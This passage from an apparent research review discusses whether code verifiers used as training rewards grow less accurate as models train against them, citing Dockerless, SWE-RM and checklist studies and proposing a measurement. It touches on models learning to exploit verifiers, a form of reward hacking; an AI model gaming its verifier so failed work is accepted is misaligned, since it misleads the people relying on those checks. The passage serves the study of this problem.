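No published study appears to have directly measured how the error rate of an evidence-based verifier changes as a model trains against it. The Dockerless results suggest that any increase in errors did limited harm in that case, because the trained model did nearly as well on real tests as one trained with test results, but the training lasted only 50 steps. The collapse in the SWE-RM experiments shows that a poor verifier can ruin training, but SWE-RM doesn't look anything up, and the researchers measured its errors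 on a fixed set of attempts. Raghavendra and colleagues leave to future work the use of their checklists as rewards and the risk that models learn to exploit them.

A direct measurement would be fairly simple for tasks with good tests. Researchers could save attempts from several stages of training, run the tests on all of them, and count how many of the failed attempts the verifier had accepted at each stage.
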